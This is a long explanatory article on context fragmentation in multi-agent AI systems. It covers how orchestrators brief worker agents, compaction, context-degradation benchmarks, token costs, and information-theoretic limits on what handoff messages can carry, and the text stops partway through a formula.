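# Context fragmentation in delegated AI systems: what workers lose when they act without the full task picture

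## How AI agents hand work to one another

Developers of AI systems increasingly divide large jobs among several AI agents. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and splits it into tasks for other agents, the workers, which usually don't see the conversation that led to their tasks. Coding assistants work this way to search large amounts of code, and research assistants do so to read many web pages at once. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that develop the Claude and GPT models, both call a worker a subagent, and their terms for the orchestrator include lead agent, main agent and root agent.

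Dividing the work saves time and leaves the orchestrator with much less to read. It also causes context fragmentation, in which the facts relevant to a task are spread across several places and the agent about to act has only some of them.

### Agents, contexts and handoffs

A language model on its own produces only text. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) explains that a model can describe an action, such as looking up a customer's record, but separate software has to perform it and return the result. An agent combines a model with software that decides what happens next, a set of tools, some form of memory, and rules about what the agent may do.

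*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a repeating cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes out its reasoning about the situation and picks a tool. The software runs the tool and adds the output to the text so far. The model reads the longer text and reasons again, until it judges the task complete or finds that it cannot go on. The full record of these steps, including the reasoning, tool calls, outputs and errors, is the agent's trace.

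Models read and write in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, and its context window is the largest amount of text it can take in. The model can draw only on its context and what it learned in training. A fact that a user told a different agent, or the same agent last week, has no effect on the next step unless software adds it to the context or the agent looks it up with a tool.

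The brief is the text an orchestrator writes to tell a worker what to do, and the report is the text the worker sends back at the end. A handoff, in the broad sense, is any point where work passes from one context to another and only a message crosses. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents uses the word only for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation and answers the user itself, not for those where a lead agent calls the specialist like a tool and stays in charge. By default, the specialist who takes over sees the entire conversation history, so a handoff in OpenAI's sense may lose nothing.

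### One delegation, step by step

An example in OpenAI's documentation shows the whole sequence. The request contains the notes for two software releases and an instruction to write a single summary. Release A adds a date filter to a search function, and existing searches keep working. Release B makes an export function return a download link instead of the file, so customers have to update their own programs.

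The orchestrator divides the job by release and starts two workers. It tells each one to extract the changes customers will notice and the steps customers must take, using only the notes for its own release. Each worker does this in a separate context. When both have reported back, the orchestrator combines their findings into one labelled summary. Little can go wrong, because neither worker needs anything the other has.

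Harder jobs depend more on what the worker's fresh context contains. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, which covers Anthropic's coding agent, defines a worker as an isolated copy of the model with its own context window, which takes a task and returns only the result. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, the worker normally receives general instructions for its type of worker, the brief, the project's files of standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read. Two built-in workers, for searching and for planning, also skip most of the standing instructions to stay fast and cheap. Anthropic therefore advises users to restate any rule the worker needs, such as an instruction to ignore a certain folder.

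Anthropic is more explicit with developers who build their own agents on the same software, telling them that the brief is the only content they pass from orchestrator to worker, so it has to include file locations, error messages and earlier decisions. Workers in Claude Code also lack the main agent's tool for asking the user questions. A worker that notices a gap in its brief can search the files, make an assumption, or finish and mention the gap in its report.

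Some designs let the orchestrator and worker keep communicating after the initial handoff. In OpenAI's current multi-agent feature, the orchestrator can send a worker more information after it starts, assign follow-up work or interrupt it. The PORCHESTRA system, described in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), gives workers the option, in their instructions, to stop and request a revision when a different task or more resources would help.

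Workers also return limited information. In Claude Code, only the worker's final message goes back to the orchestrator, which may condense it further when it answers the user. Workers can also start their own workers, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. A request that reaches the lowest layer has gone through three briefs, and the result returns through three reports.

Agents with separate contexts may still work in the same environment. In OpenAI's version, the orchestrator and its workers share one set of files, so a worker can change something another agent relies on, even though neither has a record of the other's reasoning. Claude Code has an optional setting that gives a worker its own copy of the project.

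### Four things a worker may lack

A worker with a clear brief and the right tools can still lack four kinds of information: the purpose of the task, its limits and permissions, its history (the decisions already made and the attempts that failed), and what other workers are doing.

In this invented example, a small retailer's nightly database backup has become so slow that it is still running when the shop opens, and a manager asks an orchestrator to fix it. The orchestrator finds that the table of customer orders takes up most of the space. Earlier in the same conversation, Dana, who is responsible for that table, wrote that the orders of forty customers must stay because of an open refund case. The orchestrator tries to delete old orders with one large command, which locks the table and stops the website from taking orders for two minutes. It cancels the command and decides that any deletion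 should run in small batches. Then it starts two workers. It tells the first, "Clean up the orders table: remove everything older than three years." It asks the second to compile a sales report covering the past five years.

The cleaning worker's brief is short, and nothing in it is false. The worker has a password that allows deletion. What it does not have is:

- **The purpose.** The manager wants a faster backup. Moving old orders to an archive outside the nightly backup would achieve that and would be easy to undo, but the brief mentions only removal.
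- **The limits.** Dana's request exists as a sentence in a conversation that the worker never saw. The database will accept the deletion of those forty customers' orders as readily as any other.
- **The history.** One large delete command is an obvious thing to try, and the worker has no record that it took the website down an hour ago.
- **The other worker.** If the deletion runs first, the sales report will silently omit two of its five years.

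These gaps need different fixes. The worker cannot find Dana's request in the database, but one sentence in the brief would have covered it. The worker might discover the locking problem on its own by checking the database to see how busy the table is before it starts. No brief can report what another worker will do after the orchestrator sends the brief. That requires later messages or a rule about who may change the table and when.

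The categories overlap a little. Dana's request is also part of the history because she made it earlier, but it belongs with the limits because deleting those rows would be wrong even if the deletion worked. The failed command, by contrast, only shows which method to avoid.

### Compaction: a handoff from an agent to itself

A single agent that keeps the whole job can still lose context if the job is long. Each pass through the loop adds text, and eventually the context window fills up. Cutting off the oldest text is a crude fix, because that text often contains the user's conditions for the task. A more careful method is compaction, in which a model replaces the long history with a summary and the agent continues from there. Zhu and colleagues describe a good summary as one that keeps the constraints in force, the open decisions and the state of finished work, and drops the exploration that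 led there.

Compaction is a full handoff, even though the same agent is on both sides. The agent starts with the whole trace, but after compaction it has only a message and can no longer see whatever the message omits. Suppose a single agent had done all the work on the retailer's database. After some hours of query results, its summary might read "removing orders older than three years, in small batches". This summary preserves the lesson from the failed command, which was to work in small batches, but omits Dana's forty customers.

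Zhu and colleagues consider such errors unusually damaging because they are silent, they compound as later reasoning builds on them, and nobody can recover the lost material once the original history is gone. Whether the material can be recovered depends on the system. Claude Code, for example, stores each worker's transcript in a separate file, which is unaffected when the main conversation is compacted. The lost detail may therefore survive on disk, but the agent needs a reason to look for it. Workers also compact their context when their own windows fill, so a brief that arrived complete can lose detail later.

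### Three policies for what a worker receives

A system's designer has to decide how much of the orchestrator's context to pass to a worker with the task. *AOrchestra* (2026), a paper on agents that create their own workers, compares three policies: passing only the brief, passing the orchestrator's entire history, and passing a part of the history that the orchestrator selects.

Giving the worker only a brief is close to what Claude Code ordinarily does, except that the worker also receives standing instructions and other startup material. This keeps the worker's context small but makes whoever writes the brief fully responsible for telling the worker what it needs to know.

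Passing the entire history removes that burden. Claude Code calls a worker that receives it a fork. A fork starts with the same instructions, tools and conversation as the agent that created it, and Anthropic recommends using one where any other worker would need too much background to be useful. For such tasks it can also cost less than a fresh worker, because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the identical text. A fork of the retailer's orchestrator would have Dana's message in its context, unless compaction had already removed it. Like any other worker, a fork returns only its final result.

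A full history also includes material the worker does not need, some of which can mislead it. Trellis, which makes an add-on for coding agents, recorded such a case in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A worker inherited a history that showed its parent starting workers, along with a rule that an agent must wait for any workers it has started. The worker applied the rule to itself and waited for its own completion. Trellis's fix was to tell the main agent to always start workers without the history. Codex has a setting that controls how much history a worker receives, and a user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, lists values that match the three policies: none of the conversation, a few recent turns, or everything.

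Selection is meant to pass on only the useful part of the history, and designers differ on what to include. The PORCHESTRA template gives a worker its task, the user's original question, the current and remaining steps, and further context from the orchestrator. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) breaks a task into a tree and assigns a separate orchestrator to each piece at the bottom. Each of these orchestrators receives the original task, its own objective, descriptions of the relevant larger pieces above it, and summaries of the results it depends on. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents translate mathematics into a form that a computer can check, the orchestrator can attach a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. It can also attach a memo from an earlier worker that searched for usable results, so that the next worker need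 not repeat the search.

These packages fill the gaps in purpose and history better than the other two. A condition such as Dana's reaches the worker only if it happens to be in one of the texts the orchestrator passes on.

*AOrchestra* tested the policies on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, and selection scored highest. Workers given only the brief failed because they lacked details from earlier steps. Workers given the full history often received irrelevant material, which worsened context degradation, the decline in a model's accuracy as its context grows. The sample is small and selection is the paper's own method, but the reasons for the failures are plausible. For selection to avoid both problems, the orchestrator must judge in advance which parts of its history will matter to a task it will not do itself.

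The disagreement over these policies became public in June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, Yan (2025) warned that multi-agent systems were fragile and argued that agents should share full traces. A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a system in which an orchestrator ran parallel workers, each with its own context. The system outperformed a single agent on the company's internal tests.

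## Why workers are given limited context

Designers who give workers separate contexts, as Anthropic does, withhold material on purpose. This saves time, reduces how much the orchestrator has to read, gives each worker less text to search for the facts it needs, and makes each of the worker's steps cheaper to run. Some systems also withhold information because it is confidential.

Much of this case rests on context degradation. Researchers have measured it many times since 2025, and its size depends heavily on the task.

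### How accuracy changes with length

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), whose title became a common name for context degradation, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Its main experiments hid one sentence in a long text and asked the same question, which only that sentence answered, as the surrounding text grew. Accuracy fell with length, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in short contexts.

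Chroma also added distractors, sentences on the same topic that do not answer the question. For example, when the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts.

In a broader test in May 2026, *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models on several abilities, most of them at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The models' overall scores for lengths up to 1 million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than their overall scores for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 with its reasoning mode off lost the most, 60.5%.

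The averages hide large differences between abilities. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 out of 100, but the model still scored 98.0 over the full range at learning a classification from labelled examples. Scores for understanding code fell little for most models. Some of the overall decline came from missing text rather than degradation, because the researchers cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's window.

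Other tests found milder effects. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median model of 26 lost 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and one model lost nothing. Much of the loss came from invented answers about things that weren't in the documents. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text to two older sets of questions. Accuracy dropped clearly on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several passages, but stayed comparatively stable on SQuAD, where one passage is enough.

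### Length or competing information

These results don't establish whether length itself makes models perform worse or whether longer texts simply contain more that can mislead them. If length is the problem, every token an orchestrator passes to a worker does some harm. Otherwise, a long history may be harmless once someone has removed the misleading material.

The mechanism inside the model gives some reason to suspect the material. At each step the model gives every piece of text a score and divides its attention in proportion to the exponentials of those scores. If the relevant piece scores s* and the others score s₁, s₂ and so on, its share of the attention is:

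exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

In an invented example, the relevant piece scores 6 and a thousand unrelated pieces each score −4, so the relevant piece gets 96% of the attention. Adding a second piece that also scores 6 cuts that share to 49%.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested how text length and competing sentences affect recall in five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When other sentences of the same form filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Across about 126,000 trials on all five models, the attention left on the right sentence explained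 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, and length explained at most 8%.

The result for neutral text is more convincing than the result for the other condition. Most of the errors in the other condition came from sentences that gave the river a different code. The task doesn't indicate which code is correct, so some of those errors reflect an ambiguous question. Still, an agent's trace often contains similar competing information, such as an old and a new version of a file, or a plan and its replacement. The retrieval test in *ATLAS* also includes competing information by design, which may be why scores there fell so far.

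Liu also questioned the best-known evidence that length alone does harm. In that experiment, Du and colleagues hid the added text from the model but kept the gap it left, and accuracy still fell. Liu found that hiding neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on the code task by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Such gaps never occur in training, so the gap itself may cause the drop. Length can still do harm, though, since padding the input with blank space to about 4,000 tokens cut the same model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%.

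Neutral text can also make a model follow instructions less reliably without impairing its reasoning. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic problems, twice each, after varying amounts of unrelated prose. It got 5.5% of the answers wrong with almost no prose and 6.0% wrong with 63,000 tokens of it. An instruction at the top required a final line in a set format. The model always included that line in the short version but omitted it 25.5% of the time in the longest one, usually with the right number elsewhere in the response. An agent with the full history can therefore still fail to act on a condition stated at the start.

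### Context degradation in working agents

The text that agents add to their own contexts as they work usually affects how well they perform. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested seven models on 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting final-exam details from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed fixed while the amount of material on the website and in the mailbox grew. The table gives the percentage of runs that four of the models completed correctly, out of 75 at each size.

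| Model | 8,000 tokens of material | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

These are the steepest declines in any of the large tests, but they overstate the effect of context alone. A bigger mailbox makes the job larger, with more exams to find and more exceptions to handle. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 also exceeded their context windows of 200,000 and 130,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash declined too, despite a window of about a million tokens. One reason is that most agents made hardly any more tool calls beyond 96,000 tokens of material, although there was more to read. Several workers, each handling a portion of the mailbox, might do better here even if length did no harm.

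*AgentLongBench* (2026) likewise found that context length alone did not explain why agents failed more often in longer episodes. The models struggled to track facts that changed over many steps. They also did worse when the answer was in dense tool output, even when the total context length was the same.

Anchan and Sen measured the decline step by step as gpt-oss-20b kept the running balance of a ledger. Each balance depended on earlier entries, and some transactions referred to earlier ones only by a reference number. The model got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong above 36,000. Part of that rise came from fees calculated on balances that were already wrong, and part from responses that hit the output limit. Excluding those cases, the error rate still rose from 2.1% to 59.9%. In a separate experiment, 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose had barely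 reduced the same model's arithmetic accuracy, although the two experiments ran on different software and are only roughly comparable.

Splitting the input can avoid much of this. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) reports results on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires a model to combine many items spread through a long text. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored below 20 at the longest inputs. The paper's coding agent, Volt, can send each item to a separate model call and add up the results with ordinary code. At 1 million tokens, it scored 51.3 points higher than the model alone. Claude Code, which writes its own scripts to divide the input, scored 47.0 points higher.

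The developers tested their own product, and some of its advantage comes from counting with code. The low score for the model alone is also hard to reconcile with *ATLAS*, where Claude Opus 4.6 declined the least and one of the tests came from the same benchmark. *ATLAS* ran the model at its highest reasoning effort, which may explain the difference.

### The cost of rereading

At every step of an agent's loop, the software sends the model its whole context again. In a job of 100 steps, the model processes the opening instructions 100 times.

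Anchan and Sen use a ledger to illustrate the cost. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400, so a single agent reads 1,000 + 400t tokens at step t. Over 100 transactions that comes to:

100 × 1,000 + 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 100,000 + 2,020,000 = 2,120,000 tokens

Now suppose twenty agents handle five transactions each, and each passes a 300-token summary to the next. The first agent has no summary to read:

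5 × 1,000 + 400 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 11,000 tokens

Each of the other nineteen also reads its summary five times, which adds 1,500 tokens and brings its total to 12,500. Together the twenty agents read:

11,000 + 19 × 12,500 = 248,500 tokens

The single agent reads about eight and a half times as much as the short-lived agents, and the gap widens as the job gets longer. Its reading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while theirs grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 200 transactions, the totals would be 8.24 million for the single agent and 498,500 for the short-lived agents.

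The sums leave out several costs:

- **Writing the summaries.** If each summary takes one extra call, the nineteen writers read another 62,400 tokens between them and produce up to 5,700.
- **Other output.** Reasoning and answers come on top in both designs, and providers usually charge more for output than for input.
- **Cheaper repeated input.** Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which favours the single agent because most of its input is repetition. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the single agent's bill would equal that of about 249,000 full-price tokens and the twenty agents' bill about 84,000. If repeated text were free, the single agent would be cheaper, with 41,000 new tokens against 65,700.
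- **Duplicated work.** An agent whose summary omits something may have to look it up again.

When Anchan and Sen ran a similar 100-transaction ledger on gpt-oss-20b, the single agent processed 2.0 million input tokens and the divided system processed 0.2 million. Each produced about 10,000 output tokens. On ledgers of 20 transactions, the divided system wrote twice as much as the single agent because of its summaries. The paper also models when division makes the result more reliable, which lower token use does not guarantee.

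A single agent could save just as much by compacting its context every five transactions. Separate agents are necessary only for working in parallel, and a ledger can't be processed in parallel because each balance depends on the one before.

### Anthropic's research system

Systems with many agents often cost more to run than a single agent, because they do more work. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 is the best-documented example. Its orchestrator plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts workers, typically three to five at once, and uses their findings to decide whether to start more. Another agent then matches the claims in the answer to their sources. Running the workers in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

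The system, with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. It did best on questions that split into many independent searches. For example, when asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, it divided the companies among workers and found the answers, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

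Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times as many as an ordinary agent. Early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic then added rules to the orchestrator's instructions, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research.

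### Divided context or more tokens

Anthropic says the gain arises because multi-agent systems "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". It based this on results from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%.

That analysis shows a correlation on a different test from the one with the 90.2% gain, so it does not establish how a single agent would have done with four times the tokens. The two explanations also overlap, because a single agent with a 200,000-token window cannot keep reading indefinitely and accumulates more clutter the longer it reads. Separate contexts and compaction are both ways to make a large token budget useful. Only a comparison at equal budgets can show how much separating the contexts contributes,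 and other researchers have since made such comparisons. Token use was not the only factor in Anthropic's data, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

More recent figures suggest that dividing a task need not multiply its cost. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that included calculations for several investors from long price tables. With an expert-designed system in which separate agents handled each investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. The divided system cost $555, compared with $478 for a baseline that sampled several answers and took the most common one. Frameworks that designed their own division gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the baseline's cost. Even with the expert design, GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6.

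Each investor's calculation in that task was independent of the others, and each company's board in Anthropic's example could be researched separately. Anthropic considered its design a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and in 2025 it said that most coding tasks had little work that could run in parallel.

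## When a handoff loses information and when splitting still pays

Some researchers argue from information theory that a handoff message can lose information but never add any, so a single agent with the same budget should do at least as well as a team. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the agent uses its context perfectly, which real agents don't do because of context degradation.

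### Why a message cannot add information

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) states the argument in terms of the correct answer Y, a single agent's full context C, and a message M that an agent writes from C and passes to another.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer at the start and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading C, then the information C contains about Y is the difference:

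I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

The agent that writes M has only C to work from, so M adds nothing for a reader who already has C. In symbols, I(Y; M | C) = 0. The total information in C and M is the same whichever one a reader takes first:

I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

Dropping the term that equals zero leaves:

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

Information is never negative, so I(Y; C) is at least as large as I(Y; M), which is the data processing inequality. The last term, I(Y; C | M), is the relevant information in the context that a reader of the message still lacks. The handoff loses nothing when the message includes everything in C that bears on the answer, because this term is then zero.

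Tran and Kiela derive a matching result for error rates. An agent with C could write M itself, ignore the rest of its context and answer exactly as the recipient would, so the lowest error rate it can reach is no higher than the recipient's.

Suppose 400 customers in the retailer's database have orders older than three years, including the forty in Dana's refund case. For a customer picked at random from the 400, there is a 10% chance that the old orders must stay, which amounts to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The orchestrator's context removes this uncertainty, but the brief "remove everything older than three years" leaves all of it in place. A worker with only that brief does best by assuming that deletion is fine, and it is then wrong about the forty customers Dana named. A brief that listed them would lose nothing relevant to this decision.

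Anchan and Sen credit a more general result to *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). If no agent brings in new information from outside, a central decision maker who has all the information and makes the statistically best use of it does at least as well as any network of agents that pass messages. Under a standard measure of prediction error, the extra error from communicating through messages equals the last term in the equation above.

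### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested whether real models follow this pattern, using FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, both of which require combining several facts. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts contained only the questions, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

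The sequential design is the closest to a single agent. A planner splits the question into steps, one worker handles each step with an equal share of the budget, and a final agent takes the answer from their outputs. In the parallel design, workers handle separate subtasks at the same time. In the debate design, two agents each answer the whole question, then criticise each other's answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

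| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

With only 100 tokens, the models hardly reason. With 1,000 or more, the single agent leads the sequential design by 3 to 4 points, while its lead over debate shrinks to less than one point. The single agent also tends to stop thinking earlier. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token limit, the DeepSeek model averaged 724 thinking tokens as a single agent and 2,506 in a debate.

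Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is an exception, because debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to compare several readings of the question first raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of that gap. The Gemini comparisons are also less exact, because the thinking budget in Google's interface is only a guide and actual use can be above or below it. With no limit, the single agent and the sequential design effectively tied on the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 49.1% and 48.9%.

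In these tests, each sequential worker saw the original question, the whole plan and the outputs of earlier steps, and lacked only the reasoning behind those outputs. A worker in Claude Code usually starts with much less information.

The errors give some idea of how much the handoffs contributed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential design missed, and the reverse was true of 72. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, it never appeared. An earlier worker may have left out a clue, or the workers may have wandered from the question, a problem Tran and Kiela often observed.

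### The two conditions behind the argument

The argument for a single agent holds only if that agent uses everything in its context and the workers add no new information.

Tran and Kiela distinguish the full context from the effective context, the version a model manages to use. The data processing inequality guarantees that neither the effective context nor a message contains more information than the full context, but it does not determine whether the message or the effective context contains more. A worker that makes full use of a 300-token note can therefore outperform an agent that makes poor use of a 40,000-token history. Models can also decide badly when their context is complete and accurate. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) found that GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini did unexpectedly badly when one agent received all the agents' observations, already merged without error.

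Tran and Kiela tried to find the point where the ranking reverses by damaging the models' reasoning text before the final answer. They used MuSiQue with Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens. When random tokens replaced 30% of the text, the single agent led the sequential design by 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the sequential design led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also put the sequential design slightly ahead. Deleting words did not, and neither did adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which of the four kinds of damage is the closest to what accumulates in an agent's context. The texts were all short, so the test can't show how long a real agent's context would have to grow before the ranking changed.

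New information usually comes from tools, which Tran and Kiela left out of their study. If a worker reads a file Z that isn't in the orchestrator's context, it acts on M and Z together, which may contain more than C alone. But if the single agent reads the same file, it has C and Z, which together contain at least as much as M and Z. Tools are therefore a reason to split only when the single agent would not have obtained the same material, perhaps because its window is full, it lacks access, or reading everything in sequence takes too long. In Anthropic's example of the company boards, the workers found pages that the single agent's slow searches missed.

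Ao and colleagues separate the two conditions in a formula. If H stands for all the information a planner has, its error rate is:

V(H) + e(H)

V(H) is the lowest error rate achievable with the information in H, and e(H) is the extra error from using that information badly. Suppose an orchestrator must book an outside technician, and its worker has reported only that one of two technicians is free, with each equally likely to be the free one. Even with perfect reasoning, the orchestrator would pick the wrong one half the time, so V is 50%. If it is wrong 60% of the time, e is the remaining 10 points. Reviewing the same report again can remove at most those 10 points, while asking the worker for the free technician's name can remove the other 50.

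### What a message has to achieve

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, divide successful communication into three requirements:

- **Sufficiency.** The form of the message can carry what the decision needs.
- **Selection.** The sender picks out the relevant facts and sends them.
- **Use.** The recipient draws the right conclusion from what it receives.

In their example of insufficiency, one agent can see which connector a customer ordered, another can see which connector arrived, and the agents must decide whether the connectors match. There are two types, A and B, and each is equally likely in the order and in the delivery. Whichever type was ordered, the delivered connector matches it half the time, so the first agent's honest estimate of a match is always 50%. The second agent's estimate is always 50% for the same reason, so combining the two estimates can't reveal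 whether the connectors match. If the agents instead report what they saw, such as "the customer ordered A" and "B arrived", they can tell that the connectors don't match.

Estimates do work when the agents' evidence consists of independent signs of the same fact. Suppose three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and the prior probability of a fault is 50%. Two sensors indicate a fault and one does not. Multiplying the agents' odds gives 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70% chance of a fault, which is what the raw readings imply. If the agents also share some evidence, every estimate includes it, so the calculation has to correct for counting it more than once.

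Chu and Shen tested a harder version of the delivery task, in which the capacity and temperature rating also had to meet the order's requirements. Combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 E4B. Forwarding the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Both Qwen models had calculated their own estimates perfectly, so better reasoning by the senders would not have helped. A worker's report that a code change is "probably safe" can have the same defect if safety depends on something another agent is changing.

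Two reports of equal length can also leave very different amounts of work for later. Ao and colleagues consider a service centre that can handle all but one of its appointments and needs an outside provider for the remaining one. Each appointment's record may name a suitable provider. A worker could report either whether one particular provider is available for an appointment or whether any provider is. The first report completes the plan if that provider is available. The second never completes it, but a "yes" identifies a record worth opening.

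Suppose there are 100 appointments, each with a 10% chance of having a provider from a list of 100 equally likely names. Reports about particular names offer the best chance of finishing without opening any records, but by the paper's formula they leave the orchestrator with about nine to open on average and 100 in the worst case. With the general reports, it never needs to open more than one.

### Asking before answering

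Choosing what to send is hardest when the sender can't tell what the recipient will need. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists 16 or 64 error codes and whether each requires a repair. Another agent has the current code. If the agent with the manual must send its message without seeing that code, it has to cover every code in the manual, which in theory takes about 64 bits for 64 codes. If the other agent sends its code first, the exchange takes six bits for the question and one for the reply.

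In the experiment, the messages could total only 64 tokens. That left room for seven rows of the manual, which included the right one in 29 of 100 cases. The model that made the final decision had to guess in the other 71, and it answered 74 of the 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. Asking made no difference when everyone could see the code from the start.

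The single message was less effective when a model chose which rows to send. Qwen3.5-27B sent 4.9 rows on average, although seven would fit, and included the right one in only 19 cases. In the delivery task, a length guide advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although all three relevant facts would have fit. As a result, 40 of 60 discussions with that model never mentioned the temperature requirement.

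An orchestrator writing a brief is in much the same position as the agent with the manual. A chance for the worker to ask a question before it acts removes some of the guesswork, but Chu and Shen found several limits to the benefit:

- **A compact message can work just as well.** Writing the repair decisions as a short string of hexadecimal digits fitted the whole 64-row manual into at most 33 tokens, including the code. Qwen3.5-27B then got all 50 sampled cases right without asking first.
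- **The question has to arrive.** Gemma left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right when it was supposed to ask first and 37 with the single message.
- **Asking takes more computation.** The exchange used three model calls where the single message used one, and Qwen3.5-27B processed about 12,200 tokens per case compared with 4,700.

With the compact format, a model also failed to use information it had received. A manual with 1,024 rows fitted into about 250 tokens, and the entire table reached the model that made the decision, but Qwen3.5-27B still got 3 of 25 answers wrong. It got all 25 right when it had eight times as many tokens for reasoning. These tasks are artificial, and their facts are already separated into items that can be sent. In a real project, an agent may not recognise that something in its history is worth passing on.

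### When a fresh context is worth the loss

Anchan and Sen combine context degradation and handoff loss in a model that predicts how long a task must be before splitting it is worthwhile. The model treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is g = −ln(1 − ε). Losses add up across steps, and a task with total loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G), so a loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failure.

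Their illustration uses the same ledger as their token sums. The loss at a step rises with the number of tokens in the context, c:

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

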